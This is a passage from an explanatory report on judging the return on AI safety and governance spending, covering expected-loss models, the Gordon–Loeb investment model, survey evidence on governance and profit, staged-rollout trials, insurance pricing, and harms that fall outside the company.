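
| Breach | 750 employees or more | Small mid-cap |
|---|---|---|
| Prohibited practice | €35 million | €35 million |
| Most other duties | €15 million | €3 million |
| Misleading information | €7.5 million | €1 million |

A risk platform would mostly help with the middle row. If it cut the chance of the maximum fine from 10% to 4%, the return would be −18% for the larger employer and −84% for the small mid-cap (treating a euro as a dollar). Developers of general-purpose models face a similar maximum fine under Article 101 of the EU AI Act: €15 million or 3% of turnover, whichever is higher.

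These are maximums, and most fines would presumably be lower. Authorities have to consider how serious the breach was, how many people it affected, whether it was deliberate and how well the company cooperated. A company should therefore estimate a likely fine rather than use the maximum, and add legal fees and the cost of fixing the problem. Where the EU's AI Office supervises a system directly, it can also demand daily payments of up to 5% of average daily turnover until the company complies. For this company, the maximum would be about €14,000 a day.

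The probability is even harder to estimate because there is so little enforcement history. The AI Act faced its first enforcement test only in October 2026, according to Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026). The main duties for high-risk systems don't begin until December 2027 or August 2028, depending on the type of system, so a platform bought now can't prevent a fine for breaching them next year.

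### Expected loss in information security

Security teams have a similar problem, because a firewall that works well also has no visible result. Their basic tool is the *annual loss expectancy*, the cost of one loss multiplied by how many times a year it is likely to happen. In *Managing Security Investment*, Moore (2012) calculates a safeguard's benefit as the reduction in annual loss expectancy, and its net benefit as that reduction minus the safeguard's cost. Dividing the net benefit by the cost gives the *return on security investment*.

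For example, if a data leak costs Alder $500,000 and happens 0.8 times a year on average, the expected loss is $400,000 a year. A safeguard that costs $100,000 a year and cuts the rate to 0.3 reduces the expected loss to $150,000. The benefit is $250,000, the net benefit is $150,000 and the return is 150%.

An expected loss of $400,000 a year could also come from a 0.4% annual chance of losing $100 million. A large company might treat the two risks alike, but a company that would go bankrupt if it lost $100 million should pay more to avoid the second. A report should therefore give the worst plausible loss alongside the expected loss.

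*Quantifying Automation Risk in High-Automation AI Systems* (2026) applies expected loss to Knight Capital, a US trading firm that lost about $440 million in 2012 when faulty software flooded the stock market with orders. Given a 98% chance of a software failure, a 90% chance that a failure would cause harm, and a loss of $500 million, the paper calculates an expected loss of about $441 million. Better human oversight, including a way to halt trading within five minutes, would have cut the chance of harm to an assumed 15% and the expected loss to $74 million. Better testing would have cut the chance of failure to 10% and the expected loss to $45 million. The paper concludes that oversight costing $1–5 million a year would have a "dramatically positive" return when losses run to hundreds of millions.

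That conclusion relies on hindsight. Knight Capital would not have released the software if it had thought failure was 98% likely. If it had put the chance at 1% a year, the expected annual loss would have been $4.5 million, and oversight would have cut it to $0.75 million, a benefit of $3.75 million. The return would then have been 275% if oversight cost $1 million a year and −25% if it cost $5 million. Oversight might still have been wise because the loss was big enough to threaten the firm, but the expected loss alone would not have made an overwhelming case for it.

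### The Gordon–Loeb model

Calculating a return shows whether one safeguard pays, but not how much to spend in total. Gordon and Loeb (2002), in *The Economics of Information Security Investment*, built a model to answer that question. In their notation, *v* is the chance that an attack succeeds if the company spends nothing extra, and *L* is the loss from a successful attack multiplied by the chance that someone attacks. The expected loss is then *vL*. If the company spends *z*, the chance of success falls to *S*(*z*, *v*), and the net benefit is

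[*v* − *S*(*z*, *v*)]*L* − *z*

The company should keep spending until the last dollar reduces the expected loss by one dollar, because each further dollar would reduce it by less.

To calculate that amount, Gordon and Loeb needed a formula for *S*. One of the two families they chose includes *S* = *v* ÷ (*αz* + 1), where *α* measures how well the spending works. With *v* at 50%, *L* at $400,000 and *α* at 0.00001, the expected loss is $200,000 and the best amount to spend is about $41,000, or 21% of that loss. This lowers the chance of a successful attack from 50% to about 35%. Spending more could reduce the risk much further, but the extra spending would cost more than the expected losses it prevented.

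For both families, Gordon and Loeb proved that the best amount is never more than 1/*e*, or about 37%, of the expected loss. A simpler formula shows where this number comes from. If every extra dollar cuts the remaining risk by the same percentage, then *S* = *v*e^(−*kz*), and the best amount to spend is ln(*kvL*) ÷ *k*. As a share of the expected loss, this is ln(*x*) ÷ *x*, where *x* = *kvL*, which peaks at 1/*e* when *x* equals *e*. If spending works very well, *x* is large and the best amount is a small share of the expected loss. If it hardly works, *x* is below 1 and the company should spend nothing.

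The most vulnerable system isn't always the best place to spend. In Gordon and Loeb's second family of formulas, very vulnerable systems are extremely expensive to protect. In one of their examples, spending is worthwhile only if the chance of a successful attack is between about 10% and 70%.

#### Why 37% is not a general rule

Some writers on AI have adopted the 37% limit. Darapaneni, Padmaja and Chaithra (2026), in *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI*, apply it to controls on AI agents and describe spending above it as over-insuring. But Gordon and Loeb's result depends on several assumptions that often don't hold for AI safety:

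- There is one period and one threat, and the company can make attacks less successful but not less frequent.
- Each extra dollar helps a little less than the one before, and there are no fixed costs. A monitoring system that does nothing until the company has spent $2 million on it doesn't fit.
- The company cares only about the average loss. Gordon and Loeb exclude catastrophic losses for this reason.
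- The loss is the company's own, so harm to other people doesn't count.

The limit also doesn't hold for every formula that meets Gordon and Loeb's conditions. *Investing in Cybersecurity* describes how mathematicians extended the limit to many more formulas, but Willemson's *On the Gordon&Loeb Model for Information Security Investment* gives examples in which the best amount to spend is close to 50% of the expected loss. If one condition is slightly relaxed, the best amount can be close to 100%. This can happen when enough money removes a threat completely. If a $90,000 repair would eliminate an expected loss of $100,000, the company should pay for it, although $90,000 is far more than 37% of the loss.

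Attackers also respond to defences. *Economics and Optimal Investment Policies of Attackers and Defenders in Cybersecurity* (2022) adds an attacker who also weighs costs and benefits. In that model, the best defence can cost as much as the whole potential loss, and spending based on the original model is often too low. This seems closer to the situation of a chatbot company whose users keep looking for ways around its filters. The original model is also static, and *A stochastic Gordon-Loeb model for optimal cybersecurity investment under clustered attacks* (2025) adapts it to attacks that come in bursts.

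Even where the assumptions hold, 37% is a maximum, not a target. The most useful test for an AI company is probably whether the next $100,000 of spending would reduce the expected loss by more than $100,000, whatever share of that loss the company has already spent.

### Huwyler's risk-adjusted method

Huwyler (2025), in *The Risk-Adjusted Intelligence Dividend*, adapts expected loss to AI projects. Huwyler, who teaches risk management at IE Business School, points out that an AI system removes some risks and adds others. Software that assesses loan applications makes fewer tired mistakes than a person, but it may discriminate, or become less accurate as the economy changes. The formula is

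Risk-adjusted ROI = gross benefits + risk reduction benefits − risk increase costs − total cost of ownership

The result is an amount of money, so despite its name it isn't a return in the usual sense. A company has to divide it by the cost to get a percentage.

Huwyler designed the method for whole AI projects, but a company can also use it to assess a safeguard by running it once without the safeguard and once with it. For example, a hypothetical lender's loan software brings in $2 million a year, prevents $0.3 million of human error, adds $0.6 million of expected losses from the AI's own failures, and costs $1.2 million, which leaves a net benefit of $0.5 million. A bias-monitoring tool costs $0.2 million and cuts the expected losses from AI failures to $0.25 million. This raises the net benefit to $0.65 million, so the tool adds $0.15 million, a 75% return on its cost. The second run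 should also include any new problems the tool causes, such as delays to good applications.

The method's main strength is that it makes companies include the risks that AI adds, which a sales pitch would leave out. Huwyler also recommends recording how a process performs before changing it, since companies otherwise credit AI with "phantom benefits" that came from the market or other changes. Business cases should give a 10th, 50th and 90th percentile for the return instead of one figure. The return should have a one-in-ten chance of falling below the lowest figure and the same chance of exceeding the highest.

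There is little evidence for the method. Huwyler doesn't test it on a real company, and infers from the wide spread of returns on AI projects that companies with rigorous methods can expect to do better. Differences in the quality of projects or staff could explain the spread just as well. Some of the suggested numbers also look too precise for safety work. An error margin of 20–30% may suit estimates of staff time, but an estimate of the chance of a rare accident could easily be wrong by a factor of five. Huwyler acknowledges that it is hard to assign probabilities to threats with no history, but thinks an explicit guess is better than a hidden one. That seems right, as long as readers can see that it is a guess.

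### Counting the same benefit twice

Long lists of benefits make double counting likely. Huwyler's method can count avoided penalties twice, under gross benefits as a result of fewer errors and under risk reduction as fewer compliance violations. Bevilacqua and colleagues expect a good reputation to lead to revenue eventually, so a company that counts both the value of media coverage and the sales it brings in is counting the same money twice.

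Reserves can cause the same problem. Huwyler suggests setting aside 10–15% of the AI operating budget as a reserve and treating it as a cost. The reserve is for problems the calculation left out, so a company shouldn't also use it to cover losses it has already subtracted.

Adding up risks can also overstate the total when a loss can happen only once. Gordon and Loeb give an example of two independent threats with 8% and 9% chances of causing a loss. The combined chance is 16.3%, not 17%, because the second attack does no further damage if the first has succeeded. The gap is small here, but for two threats with a 50% chance each, the combined chance is 75%, not 100%.

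A simple check is to write down, for every benefit, who would have lost or paid the money and when. If two entries describe the same loss or payment, one of them must be removed.

### Dividing the credit among safeguards

Safeguards often overlap, so their separate benefits can add up to more than the total loss. In the Knight Capital case, oversight alone would have reduced the expected loss of $441 million by $367.5 million, and testing alone would have reduced it by $396 million. These reductions add up to $763.5 million, which is more than the firm stood to lose. If the two safeguards work independently, having both would leave an expected loss of $7.5 million, so the combined saving is $433.5 million.

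The right way to divide the saving between oversight and testing depends on the decision. If Knight Capital already had better testing and was deciding whether to add oversight, oversight would save only $37.5 million, the reduction from $45 million to $7.5 million. The firm could divide the whole saving in an annual report by averaging what each safeguard saves when added first and when added second. That gives $202.5 million for oversight and $231 million for testing, which add up to the full saving of $433.5 million.

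Companies can also measure the effect of a safeguard directly. Huwyler recommends experiments that randomly assign customers to a new system or the old one. For a safety filter, this could mean knowingly leaving some customers unprotected, which may be unacceptable. Alder could instead introduce its filters in one country at a time and compare incident rates in countries that have them with rates in those that don't yet. A meaningful comparison would require enough incidents, so this method works better for common minor failures than for rare disasters.

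### Choosing the loss that justifies the budget

The size of the loss is usually the least certain number in the calculation and the easiest to adjust. For the $1 million platform that cuts the chance of a fine from 10% to 4%, a $6 million fine gives a return of −67%. Someone who wants to buy the platform could instead use the AI Act's highest ceiling of €35 million, which raises the return to 91% (again treating a euro as a dollar). But that ceiling applies only to prohibited practices, which the company may have no intention of engaging in.

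A safety team has a reason to estimate a large loss, while an executive who wants to release a product quickly has a reason to estimate a low probability of that loss. Gordon and Loeb note that their model leaves out conflicts of interest between senior managers and the head of information security.

One remedy is to have someone who doesn't depend on the budget, such as a risk officer or an outside insurer, set the loss estimates before anyone proposes a safeguard. Every proposal then uses the same estimates, so two teams can't value the same data leak at $500,000 and $5 million. The company should also keep its old estimates and compare them with what incidents actually cost.

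Alder can calculate how much an incident would have to cost for the filters to break even, which is about $44,000, instead of estimating what an incident costs and calculating a return. Directors may find it easier to judge whether a typical incident costs more than $44,000 than to judge whether a 33% return is believable.

### What to show a board

A board needs the range, the break-even point and the main assumptions, with money that the company has actually saved kept apart from losses it thinks it has avoided. For the filters, Alder's managers could write:

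> The filters will cost $3.75 million over three years. We expect them to save $0.5 million in staff time and to prevent about 30 incidents a year. The return is between −27% and 112%, depending mainly on what an incident costs. The filters break even at about $44,000 per incident. Without them, the worst plausible incident is a leak of all customer records, which could cost $40 million. We have not included harm to customers that we would not have to pay for.

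The company might not survive a $40 million loss (also an invented figure), so a board could reasonably approve the filters even if the expected return were negative. It should then record that it paid to reduce the risk of ruin, so that nobody later describes the decision as a profitable investment.

The company doesn't need to justify a legally required safeguard by its return, because the safeguard isn't optional. The board should instead compare the cost and effectiveness of different ways to meet the requirement. For optional safeguards, managers should show the board the original forecast after a year, alongside the actual costs and number of incidents. If Alder expected 10 incidents a year with the filters in place and there were 25, the board needs to know before it approves the next $3 million.

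## What surveys and studies show about whether governance spending pays

Surveys by IBM, EY and McKinsey have found that companies that do more AI governance tend to report better financial results, but the surveys can't show that the governance caused those results. A company that wants to know whether its own spending pays will probably learn more by introducing a safeguard in stages and measuring what changes.

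### The IBM and Notre Dame survey

The most detailed figures come from *The AI ethics trust engine*, which the IBM Institute for Business Value published with the Notre Dame–IBM Tech Ethics Lab in October 2025. The researchers surveyed 915 executives in 18 industries to find out what companies do about AI ethics, why, and what financial returns the executives think it brings.

The researchers sorted companies into quartiles by the share of their AI spending that went to ethics, including training, tools, staff, consultants and research. The bottom quartile spent 5% or less, and the top quartile spent 10% or more. Executives also estimated how much AI had changed their business unit's operating profit. In 2023, the average change was 34% higher in the top quartile than in the bottom one, and over two years it was 30% higher on average.

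These percentages are relative differences in the profit gains that executives credited to AI, so the top quartile didn't necessarily make 34% more profit. As an invented example, if executives in the bottom quartile credited AI with a 6% rise in profit, those in the top quartile would have credited it with about 8%. The scale of IBM's chart stops at 9%, so the real gap is probably no more than about two percentage points.

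The authors acknowledge that ethics spending explains "only a relatively modest portion of AI's benefit" and that the link most likely has to do with AI maturity, meaning how advanced a company's use of AI is. That assessment fits the evidence much better than their claim that the research "helps resolve this debate" about whether AI ethics is a business necessity.

### Why the link may not be cause and effect

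Maturity alone could produce a gap of this size. Suppose AI raises profit by 8% at mature companies and 4% at beginners, and ethics spending has no effect at either. If 80% of the top quartile and 35% of the bottom quartile are mature, their average gains are 7.2% and 5.4%, so the top quartile's is 33% higher. To rule this out, researchers would have to compare high and low spenders at the same level of maturity. IBM doesn't mention such a comparison in its description of its methods.

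Profit could also drive the spending, since a company that makes a lot of money from AI can afford a bigger ethics team. And because the same executives estimated both the spending and the profit, those who are enthusiastic about AI may have given generous figures for both. Some questions encouraged this, such as one about which benefits the company had realised from its investment in AI ethics, rather than whether it had realised any.

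IBM has an interest in whether governance spending pays because it sells AI governance software and consulting, and the report advertises both before presenting its first finding. IBM's AI Ethics Board sponsored the research, and four of the five authors helped create the Holistic Return on Ethics framework. They treat the survey as support for that framework partly because companies with a "holistic" approach projected the largest effect on operating margins by 2027, at 17.2%, but those projections aren't evidence that the approach worked.

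### What other surveys add

EY, an accounting and consulting firm that sells AI risk-management products, surveyed 975 senior executives at companies with annual revenue over $1 billion (EY, 2025). Executives whose companies monitored AI in real time were 34% more likely to report improved revenue growth and 65% more likely to report improved cost savings.

EY's 34% doesn't confirm IBM's, because IBM compared amounts of profit and EY compared how many executives reported an improvement. In a hypothetical example, EY's figure would be 34% if 59% of companies with monitoring and 44% of those without it reported better revenue growth. As with IBM's survey, the companies that monitor their AI may simply be better run.

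EY's results on losses are more relevant to safety. According to EY's *How can responsible AI bridge the gap between investment and impact?*, companies that had lost over $10 million to AI risks had an average of 4.5 of ten suitable controls in place, compared with 6.4 for those that had lost $1 million or less. This is consistent with controls preventing losses, but EY doesn't report adjusting for how much AI each company used or for what purposes.

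Estimates of losses from AI depend heavily on definitions. In EY's survey, 99% of companies reported losses from AI risks, with a conservative average of $4.4 million. Only 8% of organisations reported an AI incident in 2025 in a survey by McKinsey and Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), which gives the OECD's definition of an incident. EY's definition of a risk is much wider, and includes breaking AI rules and falling short of sustainability goals. If only 8% of companies lost $4.4 million each, the average across all companies would be about $0.35 million, and a safeguard that seemed well worth its cost under EY's average could easily lose money.

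McKinsey's *State of AI trust in 2026* (2026), based on the same survey of about 500 organisations, reports that those investing $25 million or more in responsible AI were far more likely to credit AI with over 5% of their operating profit. McKinsey concludes that this spending is a "key enabler" of value. But $25 million is an absolute amount, so the organisations that spend this much are probably large, and large companies may do better with AI for other reasons. IBM at least avoids this problem by using a share of AI spending instead.

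Perceived benefits can also conflict with other answers in the same survey. IAPP's *Can AI governance catch up to innovation?* quotes the AI Index as finding that the share of organisations crediting their responsible AI policies with fewer incidents rose by eight percentage points. Yet the share reporting any incident stayed at 8%, and among those, the share with three to five incidents rose from 30% to 50%. Only about 40 organisations (8% of 500) reported incidents, so this isn't strong evidence that the policies failed, but it is a good reason to count incidents instead of relying on impressions of whether they have fallen.

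An older academic survey has the same problem. In *Responsible AI Management*, Hirsch, Ott and Westover-Munoz report 75 usable responses from US companies in 2023, although one professional body alone had emailed the survey to 35,000 people. Every respondent reported at least some value from responsible AI management, including those who described their company's programme as nonexistent or not yet implemented. Only 25% of companies measured their own performance in this area. Hirsch and colleagues warn that companies with advanced programmes may have been more likely to respond. They also note that their study didn't compare the value with the cost.

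### Whether companies can see an effect on profit

Most companies can't yet show that AI has added to their overall profit, let alone that governing it has. Tinkoff, Van der Veken and colleagues (2026) surveyed 1,719 people in May and June for McKinsey's *The state of AI in 2026*. Only 37% said AI had contributed anything to their organisation's operating profit, about the same share as the year before.

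For *Firm Data on AI*, Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues (2026) surveyed nearly 6,000 senior executives in the US, the UK, Germany and Australia. Nine in ten reported that AI had had no effect on their company's employment or productivity over the previous three years. In EY's survey, 79% reported gains in efficiency and productivity. Much of this difference is probably due to the samples, since EY included only large companies and executives with some responsibility for AI.

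The effect of governance spending would be hard to find in a company's accounts. In IBM's survey, AI made up 10–12% of IT spending, and ethics made up 7% of AI spending in 2024. At those rates, a company with an IT budget of $50 million would spend about $0.4 million on AI ethics. If its operating profit were $100 million, even a 100% return on that spending would raise profit by only 0.4%, too little to distinguish from ordinary changes in sales and costs.

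The same calculation casts doubt on whether ethics spending caused IBM's result. A gap of two percentage points would be worth $2 million a year to this company, but raising ethics spending from 5% to 10% of its AI budget would cost only about $0.3 million. Such a large return is possible, but more likely the companies in the top quartile also differ in other ways.

In Tinkoff and colleagues' survey, the 6% of respondents whose organisations gained most from AI reported managing more AI risks than the others did. They were also about three times as likely to have fundamentally redesigned their work around AI, and more than twice as likely to spend over 15% of their technology budget on it. Because of these other differences, the survey can't show how much of their success came from managing risks.

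Many respondents who saw no effect on company-wide profit did see lower costs or higher revenue in particular departments. A company is therefore more likely to detect a safeguard's effect in one department's incidents and working hours than in its total profit.

### Designs that could identify an effect

Researchers have rarely tested AI governance this way. *What We Know about Responsible AI Practices in Industry* (Deng, Balayn and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 161 studies of how companies practise responsible AI. Of these, 106 used interviews, and only two ran controlled experiments. The review covered only studies with human participants, so it would have missed research based purely on company accounts.

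Computer security has more data on costs, but the data often have the same weakness. In a 2024 IBM survey of 604 organisations that had data breaches, those that used AI and automation extensively for security reported costs $2.22 million lower per breach. Darapaneni and colleagues caution that this is an association, which doesn't show that the tools reduced the costs. Organisations that can afford such tools may also have better staff and backups.

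#### Matched comparisons

Researchers can pair companies that are similar in size, industry and AI maturity but spend different amounts on governance. *Artificial intelligence capability and firm value* studies a matched sample of US listed companies from 2000 to 2024, using data from patents and accounts rather than executives' opinions. It finds that financial performance rises and then falls as a company's AI capability grows.

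That study is about AI capability, not governance spending, but the same approach would work for governance if companies published comparable spending figures. The main weakness of the approach is that researchers can match companies only on what they can observe. Accounts don't show how careful a company's managers are, and careful managers may both spend more on governance and avoid risky projects.

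#### Before-and-after data with a control group

A *difference-in-differences* design takes the change in a group that got a safeguard and subtracts the change in a similar group that didn't, to correct for other changes over the same period. Hans Christensen and colleagues used this kind of comparison in their study of US mines.

The method assumes that the two groups would have changed by the same amount without the safeguard. Researchers can't prove this, but they can check whether the groups had similar trends before the safeguard was introduced. *Does the AI Productivity Dividend Diminish?* (2026) demonstrates this check on artificial company data with a known effect of AI from 2023 onwards. The test found no significant difference between the groups' earlier trends (p = 0.73), as expected. Because the data are artificial, the result shows that the method can work but isn't evidence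 that AI pays.

*Talk, Walk, and Market Response* (2026) applies the method to Chinese companies, comparing them before and after the release of ChatGPT in November 2022. It concludes that companies responded to the release by exaggerating their use of AI. Companies could exaggerate their governance spending too, so researchers should look for records that are harder to inflate, such as hours worked.

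The EU AI Act's main duties begin eight months later for some types of high-risk system than for others. Comparing incidents in the two groups during those months may help researchers measure the effect of the duties, although it would be harder to see if many companies complied early.

#### Random assignment

Random selection is the best protection against hidden differences, because careful and careless managers are equally likely to end up in either group. California's safety regulator randomly chose some workplaces in dangerous industries to inspect. In *Randomized Government Safety Inspections Reduce Worker Injuries with No Detectable Job Loss* (2012), David Levine, Michael Toffel and Matthew Johnson compared 409 of these workplaces with 409 similar ones that the regulator could have chosen but didn't. Inspections reduced injuries by 9.4% and their cost by 26%, and the researchers found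 no sign of harm to employment, sales or the companies' survival.

This is strong evidence that outside checks can make workplaces safer without obvious harm to the business. It doesn't measure the return on a company's own safety budget, and outside checks may affect AI incidents differently. But it shows that researchers can measure the effect of safety work on fairly rare events.

### A staged introduction with numbers

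A company can get most of the benefits of random assignment by introducing a safeguard in some business units before others. In an invented example, an insurance company called Elm has 12 business units that use AI to answer customers. It wants staff to review every change to the AI before it goes live. Elm draws lots to choose six units to start the reviews in January, and the other six start in July. It then compares results for January through June with those for the previous six months.

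| | Incident costs before | Incident costs after | Staff hours on incidents before | Staff hours on incidents after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Six early units | $1.20 million | $0.78 million | 9,000 | 7,600 |
| Six later units | $1.10 million | $1.00 million | 8,800 | 8,600 |

Incident costs fell by $420,000 in the early units, but they also fell by $100,000 in the units that hadn't started the programme. Its estimated effect is the difference, $320,000. By the same reasoning, it saved 1,200 staff hours (1,400 minus 200). At $80 an hour, those are worth $96,000, so the total benefit is $416,000.

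The reviews took 3,000 staff hours, which cost $240,000, and the software cost $60,000. The net benefit is therefore $116,000 on a total cost of $300,000, a return of 39%. If Elm had looked only at the early units, it would have calculated a return of 77%.

The 39% return is still uncertain because a single incident can change it. If one unlucky incident accounted for $250,000 of the later units' costs from January to June, their costs would have fallen by $350,000 without it, instead of $100,000. The programme's effect on incident costs would shrink to $70,000, and the return would be −45%.

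Elm can check how easily chance could explain its result. There are 924 ways to divide 12 units into two groups of six. Elm can calculate the saving for each division, using the units' actual figures, and count how many give a saving at least as large as the real one. If more than about 46 (5%) do, the result could plausibly be luck, and Elm should report the range and keep collecting data.

Some practical details matter as much as the arithmetic:

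- All 12 units need the same method of finding incidents, or extra detection in the early units will make the programme look worse than it is.
- The later units shouldn't adopt the reviews informally before July, since this would hide part of the effect.
- Elm should choose its measures and the length of the trial before it starts, so that nobody can pick the most flattering figures afterwards.

The later units start the programme in July, and if it works, their costs should fall too, which gives Elm a second test. Every unit will then have the programme, so Elm can't use this design to measure long-term effects.

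### Insurance prices

An insurer's lower price for a safer system is more persuasive than an executive's opinion because the insurer could lose money if the safeguard fails. Suppose an insurer charges Elm $200,000 a year for cover against AI incidents, but would charge $150,000 if Elm adopted real-time monitoring. If monitoring costs $40,000 a year, Elm gains $10,000, a return of 25%, before counting any losses that the policy doesn't cover.

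The discount is only indirect evidence of the harm avoided. If the insurer expects to pay out 60% of its premiums in claims, a $50,000 discount implies that it expects claims to fall by about $30,000. The insurer may also offer a discount to win customers, or because companies that buy monitoring tend to be careful in other ways. A price based on thousands of past claims is good evidence, but insurers may be largely guessing when they price a new kind of AI risk.

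Elm also has to avoid counting the same benefit twice. If the insurer pays for a data leak, preventing the leak saves the insurer money, and Elm's share of that saving is the lower premium. Elm can add to the premium saving only the losses it would have paid itself, such as the part of each claim below the deductible.

### What a manager can tell the board

The evidence supports some claims about governance spending but not others:

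| Claim | Whether a manager can make it |
|---|---|
| "Executives at companies that spend a larger share of their AI budget on ethics credit AI with more profit." | Yes, citing IBM's survey and saying that IBM sells governance products |
| "If we spend more on AI governance, our profit will rise." | No, because none of the surveys separates governance from maturity, size and good management |
| "AI governance doesn't pay." | No, because a weak method of finding a benefit can't show that there isn't one |
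| "Outside safety checks can reduce harm without obvious damage to a business." | Yes for workplace injuries in California, but only as a reason to expect something similar with AI |
| "Our review programme returned 39% in its first six months." | Only with the company's own comparison group, the range and the number of incidents |

A manager without such a trial can still ask the board for money, but should present the expected return as a forecast. It would help to propose at the same time introducing the programme in stages, and to agree on what result would lead the company to expand, change or stop it. Elm's board might decide, for example, to continue if the programme at least covers its costs after a year.

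## Judging safety work when its benefits fall outside the company

Alder and Elm calculated their returns from money they themselves would save or lose. But safety work often protects people outside the company, so a safeguard can lose money for the company that pays for it and still be worth more to society than it costs.

Suppose Alder is about to release a new version of its assistant and could first pay $2 million for an evaluation. There is a 5% chance that the new version has a flaw that would cause $100 million of harm, and the evaluation has a 60% chance of catching it. (All of Alder's figures are invented.) Counting the harm to everyone, the expected benefit is 5% × 60% × $100 million, or $3 million. That is $1 million more than the evaluation costs, a total return of 50%.

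If Alder would bear only a fifth of the harm, through lawsuits, refunds and lost customers, its own expected benefit is $0.6 million and its return is −70%. The remaining $2.4 million goes to other people. Alder would break even only if it bore two-thirds of the harm.

Some of the benefit of safety work may also go to other companies. Trout (2025), in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, argues that developers of the most advanced AI do too little safety research partly because rivals can use the results. A serious accident at one company could damage the whole industry's reputation.

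*Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) models a market in which one company supplies a language model to several competing businesses. The supplier may spend less on safety than the amount that would maximise the industry's total profit, because it isn't paid for all the value its spending creates. Competition generally leads the businesses to spend more than that amount. If real markets work this way, underspending is a bigger concern among companies that train models than among those that build products on them.

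### Losses larger than the company

Even a law that made Alder liable for all the harm might not change its decision, because a company can't pay more than it owns. Lawyers call someone who can't pay the full amount a court orders *judgment proof*. *The Judgment Proof Problem* (Shavell, 1986) gives the example of a person with $30,000 who might cause $100,000 of harm. This person will treat the accident like one that causes $30,000 of harm. Similarly, an electricity company with $100 million in assets might build a nuclear plant that could cause billions of dollars in losses, and then spend too little on its safety.

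Suppose Alder has $20 million in assets and is liable for everything:

| Harm if the flaw gets through | Expected benefit to everyone | Total return | Alder's own return |
|---|---|---|---|
| $100 million | $3 million | 50% | −70% |
| $1 billion | $30 million | 1,400% | −70% |
| $10 billion | $300 million | 14,900% | −70% |

The harm in the last row is 100 times as large as in the first, but Alder's own return is the same because it can't lose more than $20 million.

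The problem is worst for small companies whose products reach many people. *Spreading the Risk of Scalable Legal Services* (2026) describes start-ups that sell automated legal help to thousands of users. A systematic error could cause damage many times larger than such a company's assets, and these companies often also limit their liability by contract.

The liability rule also matters. Under *strict liability*, Alder would pay for the harm however careful it had been. The evaluation would cut its chance of having to pay from 5% to 2%, and that reduction is worth $2 million only if Alder has at least $67 million to lose. Under a *negligence* rule, Alder would pay only if it had been careless. If a court would accept the evaluation as proper care, running it would remove the whole 5% chance, which would make it worthwhile for a company with $40 million. Shavell proves in general that the problem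 is less severe under negligence. With $20 million, though, Alder would skip the evaluation under either rule.

Compulsory insurance can solve the problem if insurers can see how careful a company is. An insurer covering the full $100 million would charge Alder about $5 million without the evaluation and $2 million with it (ignoring the insurer's costs and profit). Alder would save $3 million by spending $2 million, so its own return would be 50%, the same as the total return. If the insurer couldn't tell whether Alder had run the evaluation, the premium would be the same either way and Alder would gain nothing from running it. Shavell shows that compulsory insurance could then make companies less careful than they would be without insurance.

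Alder has little reason to buy this insurance voluntarily, since four-fifths of the premium would cover losses it could otherwise leave to the victims. Trout, who works for an AI insurance company, therefore proposes requiring major developers to insure against catastrophes, ideally through a specialised insurer they jointly own. Governments could instead require companies to hold a minimum amount of assets, but this would exclude companies like Alder that could afford a $2 million premium and not a $100 million reserve.

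### When the probability is a guess

The total return of 50% depends on the 5% chance of a flaw. If the chance is below 3.3%, the evaluation costs more than it saves even when Alder counts the harm to everyone. Alder might be able to check the 5% figure against its past releases, but no company has a useful record of catastrophes.

If a flaw would cause $10 billion of harm, the $2 million evaluation breaks even when the probability of the flaw is about one in 3,000. An expert who put the probability at one in 1,000 would calculate a total return of 200%, and one who put it at one in 10,000 would calculate −70%. By the rule of three, Alder would need about 9,000 releases without such a flaw to be 95% confident that the probability was below the break-even point.

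*Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) gives several reasons why these probabilities are hard to estimate. There have been few incidents to learn from, and researchers have a poor understanding of why AI systems fail. The relevant knowledge is also divided between companies, which know what their models can do, and governments, which know more about who might attack.

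The calculation stops working for harms as extreme as human extinction. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026), a paper on how developers can argue that their systems are safe, points out that even a negligible chance of extinction seems to make the expected harm infinite. Every safeguard that reduced that chance would then have an infinite return, so a company couldn't use returns to choose between them.

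### Four alternatives to a return

Alder could choose its safeguards without calculating a return. Suppose it can also pay for a trial with its own staff, which would catch the flaw 40% of the time, or an outside red team, which would catch it 80% of the time. The safeguards work independently, and each percentage point of risk removed is worth $1 million to society.

| Safeguard | Cost | Remaining chance of harm | Cost per percentage point removed | Net benefit to society |
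|---|---|---|---|---|
| Staff trial | $1.2 million | 3% | $0.60 million | $0.8 million |
| Evaluation | $2.0 million | 2% | $0.67 million | $1.0 million |
| Outside red team | $2.8 million | 1% | $0.70 million | $1.2 million |
| Evaluation and red team | $4.8 million | 0.4% | $1.04 million | −$0.2 million |

If Alder bears a fifth of the harm, it would lose money on every option in the table. Each of the four methods below would lead it to buy something, but the purchases would differ.

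#### A risk limit met at the lowest cost

A company or regulator can set a limit on acceptable risk and then look for the cheapest way to stay below it. If the limit is 0.5%, Alder has to pay for both the evaluation and the red team, because no cheaper combination gets the risk that low.

Other industries already work this way. In US aviation, the chance of a failure that would prevent a safe flight and landing should not exceed one in a billion per flight hour. UK nuclear regulators treat a risk of death to a member of the public as unacceptable above one in 10,000 per plant per year and as broadly acceptable below one in a million. Between two such limits, many industries require companies to keep reducing the risk until the cost of reducing it further would be "grossly disproportionate" to the benefit. For Alder, adding the evaluation to the red team would cost $2 million and prevent only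 $0.6 million of expected harm. People could easily disagree about whether that is grossly disproportionate, and critics call the rule vague.

A limit on risk covers harm to society no matter who bears it. Koessler and colleagues add that setting the limit in advance prevents a company from seeing its risk estimate first and then deciding that this level is acceptable. But a company can still meet the limit by underestimating the risk. The limit is also hard to choose. According to a survey they cite, the acceptable yearly chance of an accident that kills 1,000 people varies by a factor of 100,000 between industries and countries. Until risk estimates improve, they recommend using limits to inform decisions about AI but not to determine them.

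According to *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026), AI companies mostly use capability thresholds, which describe what a model can do, often without specifying how likely harm is or how bad it would be. Stelling and colleagues scored one company's safety framework 4% on setting a risk tolerance, partly because the framework ruled out "severe harm" without defining it.

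#### Cost per unit of risk reduced

The staff trial is the best value by this measure. Alder doesn't need to put a price on a life or an injury, or know the chance of a flaw. All three safeguards are meant to find the same flaw, so their ranking would be the same whether that chance was 5% or 0.05%. This makes the method especially useful for rare disasters.

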